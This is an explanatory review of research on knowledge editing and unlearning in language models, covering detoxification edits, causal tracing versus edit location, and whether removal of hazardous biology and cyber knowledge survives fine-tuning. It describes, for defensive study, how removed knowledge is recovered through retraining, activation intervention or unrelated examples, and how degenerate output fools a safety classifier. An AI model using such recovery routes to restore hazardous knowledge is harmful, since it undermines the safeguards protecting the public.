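Some researchers have tried to make models safer by editing how they respond to harmful requests. ROME and MEMIT are poorly suited to this because a request for help with a crime does not have one subject and one short answer. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, therefore tested two other editors on six models with 7–8 billion parameters. DINM chooses where to edit by comparing a model's activations on safe and unsafe text, while FT-M fine-tunes the model on attack prompts paired with safe answers.

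With a high learning rate, DINM almost eliminated unsafe responses on 50 test prompts, but Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B then produced almost nothing except repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car." An automatic safety classifier counts such output as safe, a result Dong and colleagues call "pseudo-detoxification". Lower learning rates caused less repetition but left more unsafe responses. Only Qwen2-7B avoided noticeable repetition under DINM, but it became repetitive under FT-M.

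They then counted both unsafe and repetitive responses as failures, chose the best settings for each model, and edited ten unsafe examples one after another. Failures fell steadily only in Llama-2-7B. Three models became repetitive, and in Ministral-8B the edits interfered with each other, so unsafe responses increased. Qwen2-7B improved at first but got worse after more than eight edits. They tried only one random order, though a method that fails in a random order is already unreliable.

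Results also varied by language. DINM reduced Qwen2-7B's unsafe responses to 100 English prompts from 84 to 7. After an edit in English, the model gave only 3 unsafe responses when tested in Chinese. For most of the other models, edits in English did not transfer well to other languages.

Even the successful cases are closer to refusal training than to unlearning. The edited model learns to give a safe response to an attack, but the experiments did not test whether the knowledge needed for an unsafe one remained in the model.

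### Overwriting, disrupting and deleting

ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND overwrite an answer. In the worked example, the key (1, 0) no longer leads to (2, 0), and the old value can't be recovered from the new matrix alone. But the model may have learned the same fact in other forms. "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits, so a harmful fact edited in one direction could still be available to someone who asks about it in the other.

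RMU disrupts retrieval by changing what the later layers receive when the text is hazardous, without changing those layers' weights. Any knowledge in those layers remains available if their input returns to normal. Shankar and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers intervened on an unlearned model's activations, without changing its weights, and raised its score on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7%. The model had scored 64.4% before unlearning, so the knowledge was evidently still there. A method called SEUF makes the change more targeted by confining unlearning to selected experts in a mixture-of-experts model, but Jin and colleagues note that those experts stay in the model.

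If the content were deleted, neither the model's outputs nor its activations would contain anything learned from the hazardous material. Shankar and colleagues call this "true forgetting" and conclude that none of the methods they reviewed achieves it. Removing an expert or a neuron deletes parameters, but it deletes the knowledge only if no other part of the model can supply it.

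## Does knowing the location make an edit better?

ROME and MEMIT edit the layers where causal tracing found the largest average effects, and they usually succeed. Their success supports the tracing only if the same edits would have done worse elsewhere. Several groups have since compared edits at traced locations with edits at other layers or at randomly chosen components.

### Edits in layers with weak traces

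Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made this comparison in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that the model completed correctly, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They then used ROME to write a false answer for each fact, trying nine layers separately. Their rewrite score is the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves:

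rewrite score = (*P*(after) − *P*(before)) ÷ (1 − *P*(before))

*P* is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 2% to 51% scores 0.5.

Facts with a stronger trace at a layer were generally no easier to rewrite there, which suggests that tracing doesn't show where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, the correlation between trace strength and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers it was close to zero. The average rewrite score at layer 6 was 99%, even though many facts had their strongest traces in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

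Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variation probably came from failures at that layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. The choice of layer predicted scores on rephrased prompts less well, but tracing still added little, raising the share of variation explained from 27.9% to 30.3%.

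Tracing might still be a better guide to erasing a fact than to replacing it, which would matter more for harmful knowledge. Hase and colleagues tested five kinds of edit with four methods, including these:

| Aim of the edit | Method | Variation predicted by layer | By layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a false answer | ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Erase the right answer | ROME | 85.7% | 85.8% |
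| Erase the right answer | MEMIT | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Strengthen the right answer | Fine-tuning five layers | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Get the right answer despite a noisy subject | Fine-tuning five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Hase and colleagues designed the last task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, and it has little practical use. Even there, tracing added only 3.2 percentage points, the most in any combination. Results were similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and for 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. Noise could explain some of the missing correlation, since Benz and colleagues found that rewording a prompt can move the traced layer, but a measurement that noisy would still be a poor guide to editing.

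### How an edit can work in the "wrong" layer

Causal tracing shows which activations carry information about the answer. An edit only needs a place from which it can change the output. When ROME searches for a new MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris", all the later layers run as usual, so the search takes their contributions into account. In an invented example, layers 16 to 20 add 8 points to the model's raw score for "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 could leave those points in place and succeed by adding 12 points to "Paris". (It might also change what the later layers add, since they receive its output.)

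Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it. They leave the hypothesis for others to test.

If this is right, a high rewrite score doesn't show whether an edit replaced the old information or merely outweighed it. The difference matters little when correcting an outdated fact but a great deal when removing harmful knowledge, because the original material may still be in layers that the edit didn't touch.

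Their results are about which layer to edit, so tracing can still be useful in other ways. For example, it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

### A good layer for the whole model

The choice of layer clearly affects how well an edit works, even if tracing individual facts doesn't help with that choice. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, asked whether one fixed layer would work for every fact. They used a variant of ROME to edit facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, then compared the best layer for each fact with the layer that was best on average.

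On CounterFact, the fixed layer succeeded on 98.7% of edits in GPT-2 XL, compared with 100% for the best layer per fact. In the other two models, the difference was at most 0.05 percentage points. The gaps were largest on WikiBio, a dataset with longer queries, where the fixed layer reached 85.4% in Gemma3 and the best layer per fact reached 93.0%. These gaps overstate what better localisation could achieve, because the researchers chose the best layer for each fact after seeing the results. The layer that causal tracing suggested did worse than either, at 68.2%.

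Good layers were in different places in different models, but were largely the same across datasets within a model. They therefore can't simply be the places where particular facts are stored. To find them without trying every layer, Datta and colleagues score each layer *L* by

score(*L*) = Σ *g*ₗ(old answer) · *g*ₗ(new answer)

Each *g*ₗ is the gradient of the model's error on one of the answers with respect to that layer's weights, and the sum runs over a sample of facts. The score is high when changes to the layer's weights strongly affect the old and new answers in similar ways. On a set of factual questions, editing the highest-scoring layer gave 98.5% success in GPT-2 XL and 95.4% in Gemma3, compared with averages of 85.4% and 82.0% for three random layers. In LLaMA2, the advantage was only half a percentage point.

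Layers chosen by causal tracing also did better than random layers in their tests, so tracing's average results are somewhat informative. But the layer where the traced effect peaks may still be a bad one to edit. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge with few examples, reports that the effect at the subject's last token peaked in the bottom layers of Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.2, and that editing such low layers significantly damaged general ability. *ZeroUnlearn* edits middle layers instead.

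### Tracing and editing in diffusion models

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also compares tracing with editing in the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream. It applies MEMIT to four neighbouring layers at a time, moving up through each model, and compares the edit's success with the average tracing effect in those layers. In LLaDA, the rank correlation was 0.98, so layers with stronger tracing effects were almost always better to edit. In Dream, it was only 0.33. Tracing effects fell after the early-to-middle layers, but edits kept working across a much wider range of layers.

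Faulty tracing is unlikely to explain the result in Dream, since gradient attribution and MLP knockout identified the same layers. The high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares averages, and the experimenters used different datasets for tracing and editing. A range of layers can have strong traces and be good to edit on average, even if a strong trace for one fact doesn't make that fact easier to edit. Neighbouring four-layer ranges also shared three layers, so the correlation rests on fewer independent observations than it might seem.

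The best token to edit can also differ from the one where tracing peaks. In DiffuGPT-m, tracing peaked at the subject's first token, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the subject's last token.

An edit in a good location can also fail for reasons unrelated to location. In LLaDA, success fell from 92% for one-token answers to 27% for four-token answers, while in LLaMA-3 it fell only from 98% to 89%. MEMIT had optimised the edit for an entirely blank answer, and the edit often stopped working once the model had filled in some of the blanks. Including partly filled answers in the optimisation raised success on four-token answers to 73% without changing the edited layers. The same amount of optimisation on blank answers alone raised it to only 39%. Most harmful procedures are far longer than four tokens, so choosing the right layer would solve only part of the problem.

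### Unlearning when the location is known

Making a model forget hundreds of facts is harder than editing one. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied this harder task in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, where Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B had to forget 10% of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They used each of three existing localisation methods to select a tenth of the models' MLP value vectors (the vectors that individual neurons add to the output), then applied NPO to only those vectors or to a random tenth.

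They measured how much of an answer's opening a model needed before it could complete the rest. They then mixed the original and unlearned weights in different proportions, plotted forgetting against retention, and took the area under the curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off. Random vectors did best in both models. In OLMo2 they scored 0.582, compared with 0.508–0.542 for the three localisation methods. In Llama they scored 0.529, compared with 0.525 for the best localisation method.

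The localisation methods might simply have chosen the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues put the knowledge in a known place:

1. They trained a model on the 90% of the data it was supposed to keep.
2. They chose a random tenth of its value vectors and trained only those on the other 10%, so everything the model learned in this step was in those vectors.
3. They made the model unlearn that 10% by changing either the same vectors or an equally large random set that didn't overlap with them.

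Knowing the location made no measurable difference. With NPO in Llama, the right vectors scored 0.619 and the wrong ones 0.625. With RMU, the scores were 0.502 and 0.506. Across four unlearning methods and both models, no difference came close to statistical significance. Five repetitions can't rule out a small benefit, but they make a large one unlikely on this measure.

However, the measure doesn't show whether unlearning changed the weights that held the knowledge, which matters for safety. When Lee and colleagues trained the wrong vectors, they froze the ones that stored what the model had learned about the authors, so the trained vectors must have counteracted the frozen ones. This model seemed to have forgotten as much as the model in which the vectors storing the knowledge were trained. Lee and colleagues didn't train either model further, so their results don't show whether the knowledge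 would return more easily in the model where those vectors stayed frozen.

They also acknowledge that the set-up is artificial, since ordinary training doesn't confine new knowledge to a chosen tenth of the vectors.

### Hazardous biology and moving targets

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) included hazardous knowledge in a similar comparison. They located a circuit, a set of connected components that largely reproduces a behaviour, and allowed unlearning to change only those components. They compared this with changing the same number of random components and with changing the whole model.

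| Components changed | WMDP biology (lower is better) | Ordinary science questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Located circuit | 26.4% | 45.7% |
| Random components | 28.4% | 44.1% |
| Whole model | 31.5% | 46.7% |

Editing the located circuit worked better than editing random components by only about two percentage points on both tests. Most of the extra forgetting compared with whole-model training came from limiting the changes to some of the components, even randomly chosen ones. Editing the attention heads Tian and Zhou selected removed more hazardous biology knowledge than editing random heads, by a similarly small margin.

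Chen and colleagues argue that a location found before training goes out of date because training changes which components matter. In an arithmetic task, 800 located components of Mistral-7B had no substantial advantage over 800 random ones. The researchers then restricted a new run using the circuit from a model that had already completed unrestricted training. This improved both arithmetic and the ability they wanted to preserve. The result is good evidence for their explanation, but a developer using this method would first have to complete an unrestricted training run to find the circuit.

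Attention components shifted more during training than MLPs did, and knowledge editing and unlearning depend mainly on MLPs. Chen and colleagues therefore call the success of localisation in these tasks an "illusion of effectiveness". That seems too harsh, because if MLP locations stay more stable, they are a better guide for removing knowledge, even if the same approach fails for arithmetic.

Location may also matter more when there is no retain set to protect other knowledge. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) found that, in models that process both images and text, editing the located MLP layers was important for forgetting chosen people selectively using only examples of what to forget. The study combined causal tracing with weight-transplant tests, so it didn't rely on activations alone.

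### Looking up a fact and producing the answer

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) argues that the problem is which components researchers have been locating. When a model answers a question about an athlete's sport, early MLPs add the sport to the athlete's representation, and later components turn it into an answer. Causal tracing scores components by their effect on the output, so it may favour the later ones. Editing those could block one way of producing the answer but leave the sport in the representation, where the model could still use it in other ways.

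To find the lookup stage, the researchers trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. For CounterFact, where the answers are too varied for such probes, they identified the components that write the answer directly, then looked for the MLPs that supply those components with information. They fine-tuned only the chosen components, with the same number of trainable parameters for the lookup, output-based and random selections.

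In one experiment, they tried to make models forget which athletes play basketball. This table shows how often the models still gave the right sport:

| Components trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

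Edits guided by attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching, seemed to remove the knowledge completely when tested on the original prompt, but the model could still choose the right sport from a list about three quarters of the time. In another experiment, the researchers edited models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with the wrong sports. Models edited at the lookup stage chose the new sport in multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than models edited anywhere else.

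The researchers then retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered about 20% of the forgotten information after lookup edits and up to 63% after edits chosen by causal tracing. The retraining data didn't include the second half of the athletes, so the recovered answers had probably survived the edit in some form.

This supports lookup edits over edits based on causal tracing, but not clearly over edits that ignore location. In the detailed results, training the whole model, all MLPs or random components was "competitive" with lookup edits at resisting recovery. The researchers also learned little from the retraining test on CounterFact, where no edited model recovered more than 7%.

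Lookup edits also left the least trace of the original sport when researchers probed the models. After edits based on causal tracing, probes could still detect it in early layers almost perfectly. This test somewhat favours lookup edits, because the researchers had used the same kind of probe to choose where to make them. In Gemma-2-9B, edits to the whole model or to random MLPs did about as well as lookup edits.

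### How far the studies conflict

Guo and colleagues say their work qualifies Hase and colleagues' conclusion, and the two sets of results are compatible. On the original prompts, Guo and colleagues also found that edits worked about equally well almost wherever they made them. Differences between locations appeared when they changed the question format or retrained the model, which Hase and colleagues had not done. They also looked for a stage of processing that many facts share, whereas Hase and colleagues tested whether a trace predicts the best layer to edit for each fact.

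Guo and colleagues conflict more directly with Lee and colleagues, since both groups compared located parameters with random ones. Their results partly agree, because random components also resisted recovery well in Guo and colleagues' tests. They differ on whether location can help at all, but they tested different kinds of location. Lee and colleagues drew both the right and the wrong vectors from across the whole model, so each set included early and late layers. Their experiment therefore could not show whether edits work better when they intervene early, before a fact becomes available to the rest of the model. Guo and colleagues claim this advantage for lookup edits.

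For ordinary fact editing, a developer can skip the tracing and try several layers, as researchers did with diffusion models. For harmful knowledge, the result depends on how the developer scores those trials. A developer who scored the basketball experiment on the original prompt alone would have preferred attribution patching (0.0%) to the lookup layers (0.2%).

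## Do edits and removals of knowledge survive further training?

Researchers usually test an edit right after making it. But people keep training the models they download, mostly for reasons unrelated to the edited facts, such as teaching a model about a company's products or improving its maths. The edit may no longer work by the time anyone uses the model. Researchers have measured this more thoroughly for ordinary facts than for hazardous ones, and the causes are also easier to see with ordinary facts.

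### Edited facts after ordinary fine-tuning

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured how many edits still worked after fine-tuning, in 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and training method. They used MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND to write 100 to 10,000 facts into GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then fine-tuned the models on unrelated material, mostly commonsense reasoning questions, using full fine-tuning, LoRA or DoRA (a close relative of LoRA). They also tried a DeepSeek model but dropped it because editing worked so poorly, with about 20% success at 1,000 edits and 0.4% at 10,000. The results therefore cover only models that can be edited reasonably well.

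The table shows success rates for 10,000 edits on zsRE, a question-answering dataset. An edit counts as a success only if the new answer is the model's top choice.

| Model | Editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 96.6% | 66.5% | 89.4% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 89.8% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 62.6% | 20.3% | 63.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 62.3% | 25.8% | 22.1% |
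| Llama-2 | MEMIT | 48.6% | 48.6% | 14.0% |
| Llama-2 | AlphaEdit | 84.3% | 46.0% | 24.4% |

In GPT-J, full fine-tuning did little harm to MEMIT's edits, and LoRA did much more. In Llama-2, full fine-tuning destroyed most of the edits, and LoRA did no harm. The effect of full fine-tuning differed just as much between the models with only 100 MEMIT edits, where it lowered the success rate from 99% to 98% in GPT-J and from 86% to 23% in Llama-2.

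On zsRE, LoRA cut GPT-J's edit success rate by 22% of its starting value and full fine-tuning cut it by 5%, averaged over both editors and all three numbers of edits. The drops were 45% and 35% for GPT-2 XL, and 25% and 74% for Llama-2. Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning removes the most edits, which is true on average but would mislead anyone working with GPT-J.

The choice of editing method also made a large difference. After LoRA fine-tuning of Llama-2, AlphaEdit's success rate fell by 43% on average and MEMIT's by 7%. After full fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit's fell by 73% and MEMIT's didn't fall. MEND's success rate fell more evenly, by 17 to 19 percentage points after DoRA fine-tuning in all four models.

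It is unclear why GPT-J held up so well. Cheng and colleagues suggest that its wide MLPs help, with 16,384 neurons per layer compared with 14,336 in Llama-2. However, the second figure is the width of Llama-3.1-8B. The explanation also doesn't fit GPT-2 XL, which has only 6,400 neurons per layer and kept its MEMIT edits intact through full fine-tuning. The same training recipe may instead have changed some models more than others.

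The size of the loss also depends on how it is measured. For GPT-J with 10,000 MEMIT edits, LoRA fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 30 points on zsRE but only 5 on CounterFact, where an edit succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one. In the abstract, the greatest loss on zsRE is 25.27% of successful edits, for AlphaEdit in GPT-J, but in the table above, the success rate for that case falls from 89.8% to 50.0%. If each edit either works or fails, at least 44% of the successful ones must have stopped working.

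Losing an edit doesn't always bring the old answer back. One edit changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". New answers that were common words, such as "English" or "piano", tended to last, while rare ones such as "Lecanorales" tended to disappear. This matters for safety edits because a laboratory detail that changes from one wrong value to another is still useless to an attacker, even though zsRE's score counts the edit as failed.

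### Do edited facts fade faster than a model's own?

Fine-tuning can make a model forget anything, so some of this loss might be unrelated to editing. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts in GPT-2 XL with 100 facts the model had learned in pretraining. They then trained it in four ways: on web text, other facts in the same format as the edits, film review classification, and instructions paired with answers. They filtered out any training examples related to the edits.

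After each kind of training, the model still gave about 80% of its own facts but generally fewer of the edited ones. ROME and MEMIT's edits survived least well in three of the four cases. In the fourth, where the model was trained on facts in the same format as the edits, ROME's survived best, so the edits seem to depend partly on the form of the prompt. Edits made with MALMEN, an editor of the same type as MEND, survived almost as well as the model's own facts except in that fourth case. The comparison is a little unfair to the editors because Wen and Zhang chose facts the model was very sure of for both groups, so the edited answers had to displace unusually strong old ones.

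They also tested whether freezing layers protects an edit. With the edit in layer 1, they trained only the layers above a threshold, and retention rose as they raised the threshold. When they trained only the layers after layer 40 (of 48), edited facts lasted as well as the model's own facts. Because training fewer layers might in itself do less damage, they ran a second experiment that always trained five layers at a time, with the edit in layer 10. Retention was lowest when those five were centred on layer 10.

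Cheng and colleagues' results agree with Wen and Zhang's if figures from their main results replace some doubtful ones: leaving the edited layers alone then preserved slightly more edits than training every layer. They report that Llama-2 kept 98% of 100 AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact after training in all layers, 72% after training in only the non-edited layers, and 66% after training in only the edited ones. The 98% would make leaving the edited layers alone worse than training everything, but the main results give 61% or 66% for Llama-2 after training in all layers, and the 98% matches the figure there for GPT-2 XL. The same mismatch appears at 1,000 edits.

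Freezing layers helps a developer who edits a model and then trains it further in-house. It does not protect against people who download the weights, because they choose which layers to train.

### Why fine-tuning disturbs an edit

At each training step, the change to a weight is proportional to the input that reaches it:

change in *W*ᵢⱼ = −η δᵢ *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is the activation entering the weight, δᵢ measures how the error depends on the output, and η is the step size. Training text that uses the same inputs as an edited fact will therefore alter the edited weights, even if it never mentions the fact. The formula describes plain gradient descent. Common optimisers rescale the steps, so small gradients can still move a weight noticeably.

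An edit can also weaken even if its own weights stay fixed. MEMIT and AlphaEdit attach a new value to a particular key, which the layers below produce. If those layers change, the edited matrix receives a different key. In the worked example for AlphaEdit, the edited key was (0.8, 0.6), and the update could act only through the first entry. If fine-tuning turns the key into (0.6, 0.8), AlphaEdit's update delivers 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 75%, of the intended change. ROME's update would deliver 96% if the old keys were spread evenly.

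Losing only part of an edit may change the answer, because an edit can succeed by outweighing old information that is still in other layers. If an edit adds 12 points to the raw score for "Paris" and later layers still add 8 to the score for "Seattle", the model answers "Paris" by 9 to 8 when 75% of the edit remains. At 60%, the edit adds only 7.2 points and the model answers "Seattle" again. Facts from pretraining probably last longer because they appeared in the training data in many wordings and the model can retrieve them in several ways.

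Cheng and colleagues' measurements of activations are consistent with this. Editing produced small changes, mostly from the edited layers onward. Fine-tuning produced much larger changes in every layer and in a nearly unrelated direction, so it didn't need to oppose the edits to disrupt them. Edits that lasted had changed the activations more to begin with.

Their explanation for AlphaEdit's fragility is less convincing. AlphaEdit writes into directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, and they argue that fine-tuning can overwrite those directions without penalty. But if the training text hardly uses them either, the gradient there is close to zero and the weights will barely move. Shifting keys could explain the fragility better, since AlphaEdit can use fewer directions, though neither study tested this.

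### Deeb and Roger's test for hidden knowledge

With harmful knowledge, the developer wants the old answer to stay gone, whatever replaces it. Fine-tuning the model on the forgotten material can't show whether it was gone, because a higher score might only mean that the model learned the material again. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made Llama-3-8B unlearn a set of independent facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when an unrelated one did, so if the model also recovers the untrained fifth, those facts must have been in the weights all along.

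Under their strict definition of removal, nobody should be able to work out the removed answer from the final weights by any method. For example, if a model has truly unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, its final weights should be the same, apart from random variation, whichever year is correct. Formally, the mutual information *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) must be zero, where *U*(θ) is the weights after unlearning and *Y* is the answer.

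They tested RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and WMDP questions from which they had removed overlapping items. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%.

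This number slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 65% on four-choice questions and the unlearned one gets back to 57.2%, the recovery rate is 88%. If we count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, it is 32.2 ÷ 40, or about 80%. The conclusion is the same either way. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material dropped to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates.

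They checked the test on facts a model had never learned and on facts known to remain after unlearning. A model that had never seen a list of invented birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones after training on the rest, so little information leaked between the groups. They then taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, and unlearned some of them by training only the second half, so they knew the facts were still present. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly restored it to 83%.

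Birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove than facts from pretraining. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, about what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes, which are easy to reverse. Many studies of unlearning use TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors whom the model first learns about through fine-tuning. These studies may therefore overstate how well removal would last for hazardous knowledge.

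A low recovery rate is weaker evidence that facts were removed than a high rate is that they were only hidden. If a method hid each fact in a different way, retraining on some of them might not uncover the others. The test also requires facts that nobody could infer from one another, so it can't be used for skills such as programming, or probably for most of what it takes to carry out a laboratory procedure.

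### Training against a simulated attack

Since 2024, researchers have tried several ways to make removal last. One way is to rehearse the recovery during unlearning. Fan and colleagues proposed in 2025 to use sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which replaces the usual objective with

minimise over θ the largest value of *L*(θ + ε), for all ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

*L* is the unlearning loss and ε is a small change to the weights θ. Each step looks for the nearby change that would undo the most forgetting, then adjusts the weights so that the model still forgets after that change. This produces a flat region of low loss instead of a narrow dip, so later training has to move the weights further before the knowledge returns. The method protects only against weight changes up to a distance of about ρ, and long fine-tuning can move the weights well beyond that.

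Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tried SAM with several unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using Deeb and Roger's test. The original model scored 64.0% on hazardous biology. After RMU and retraining, it scored 49.8% without SAM and 49.0% with it. For MLP Breaking, which pushes each MLP's output away from its original direction, SAM lowered the score after retraining from 58.8% to 48.5%. SAM helps some methods, but by itself it didn't make any of these removals last.

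ALMPU, whose search for important attention heads Tian and Zhou used as a first step, applies a similar idea to activations. It alternates between two kinds of training. The first uses RMU's objective to change the weights and remove knowledge of hazardous biology. The second keeps the weights fixed and learns small vectors to add to the chosen heads' outputs to restore the original answers. The next round of unlearning then has to work despite those vectors.

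Zephyr-7B answered 64.6% of WMDP's biology questions correctly before any unlearning. After the model had unlearned hazardous text, Tian and Zhou trained it further on passages from that text.

| Passages in the further training | After RMU | After ALMPU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 29.9% |
| 10 | 48.4% | 33.3% |
| 20 | 61.8% | 45.4% |
| 50 | 63.9% | 57.8% |

After ten passages, 90% of the original drop remained with ALMPU and 46% with RMU. After fifty, 20% and 2% remained. ALMPU therefore meant that restoring the knowledge took three to four times as much training, but most of it still came back. Choosing the right heads contributed little. When Tian and Zhou disturbed every head in the layer, the score after fifty passages was 56.9%, slightly better than with the chosen heads, although the initial removal was weaker.

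ALMPU withstood harmless training no better than RMU. After 500 passages of Wikipedia text, ALMPU scored 31.9% and RMU 31.5%, while NPO had risen to 60.2%. RMU looks very durable in this test, which was mild. Shankar and colleagues describe an experiment in which a handful of unrelated examples restored most of what RMU had removed. Ordinary instruction data did the same in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. How durable a method appears depends heavily on the training that follows. Tian and Zhou also tested only one model on one subject.

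### Directions that recover slowly

Xiao and colleagues studied which effects of unlearning disappear after retraining. They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's MLP activations on the text to be forgotten and split them into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mainly changed the first few components, which account for most of the variation. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along these components, but much less of the change along the minor ones.

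They explain this with a simplified model of training, in which the share recovered along component *k* after *T* steps is roughly

recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* σₖ² *T*)

where σₖ² is the variance along that component and *c* is a constant. Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 1. By the time retraining has recovered 90% of the change along the first, it has recovered only about 2% along the second. Reaching 90% there would take a hundred times as many steps.

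Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average direction and the largest components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. This pushes the forgetting into the remaining directions. They often combined MCU with CIR, an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang that filters the most common directions out of each weight update. The table gives accuracy on held-out hazardous questions, before and after retraining on the other questions.

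| Method | Cyber: unlearned | Cyber: retrained | Biology: unlearned | Biology: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 25.9% | 31.4% |
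| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The last three rows are far better than anything Deeb and Roger found in 2024, and these models' MMLU scores stayed within a point of the original 65.1%. Most of the improvement comes from CIR. MCU added almost nothing to plain RMU. On the cyber questions, adding SAM last worked better than adding MCU last, although Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's benefits as limited and inconsistent.

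MCU's own contribution seems real but modest. Among models that had forgotten equally well, adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR lowered the score after retraining from 38.9% to 32.6% on cyber and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology. Removing middle-ranking or random directions instead of the largest ones didn't have this effect on cyber. MCU also lowered scores after retraining in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, so the benefit isn't limited to Llama.

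The test sets were very small, however. Xiao and colleagues started with 203 cyber questions and 144 biology questions and held out a fifth of each for testing, or about 41 and 29. They scored the probability a model gives to the right answer, which is steadier than counting right answers, but a gap of three or four points on 29 questions is weak evidence. They also didn't test whether jailbreaks would bring out the knowledge.

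### Weights that ordinary text doesn't use

Under the gradient formula, a weight won't change during later training if its input stays at zero. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, built a predictor and an unlearning method on this idea. They reasoned that an edit should last through training on harmless data if it changes weights that the model uses heavily for hazardous text but hardly at all for harmless text.

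A large change to a model's weights does not necessarily remove knowledge. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the MLPs of Qwen2.5-14B, which moved the weights almost as far as their own method did, but accuracy on WMDP's cyber questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. This showed a flaw in earlier researchers' suggestion that removal lasts longer the further unlearning moves the weights.

Their predictor, the forget-retain alignment gap, scores where the changes fall. For each weight it computes two kinds of importance:

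*F*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| × (*x*ⱼ on hazardous text ÷ *x*ⱼ on harmless text)

*R*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| × (*x*ⱼ on harmless text ÷ *x*ⱼ on hazardous text)

gap = cos(*F*, *D*) − cos(*R*, *D*)

*D* holds the squared change in each weight, and cos is cosine similarity. A weight of size 2 whose input is four times as active on hazardous text has *F* = 8 and *R* = 0.5, so changing it raises the gap.

Across 30 models that had learned and then unlearned facts about TOFU's invented authors, the rank correlation with how much knowledge was recovered was −0.78 for the gap and −0.36 for distance. A perfect predictor would score −1. Without the models from Chen and colleagues' own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. The gap mostly separates methods that change selected weights from methods that change nearly all of them slightly, and it is poor at ranking models within the second group.

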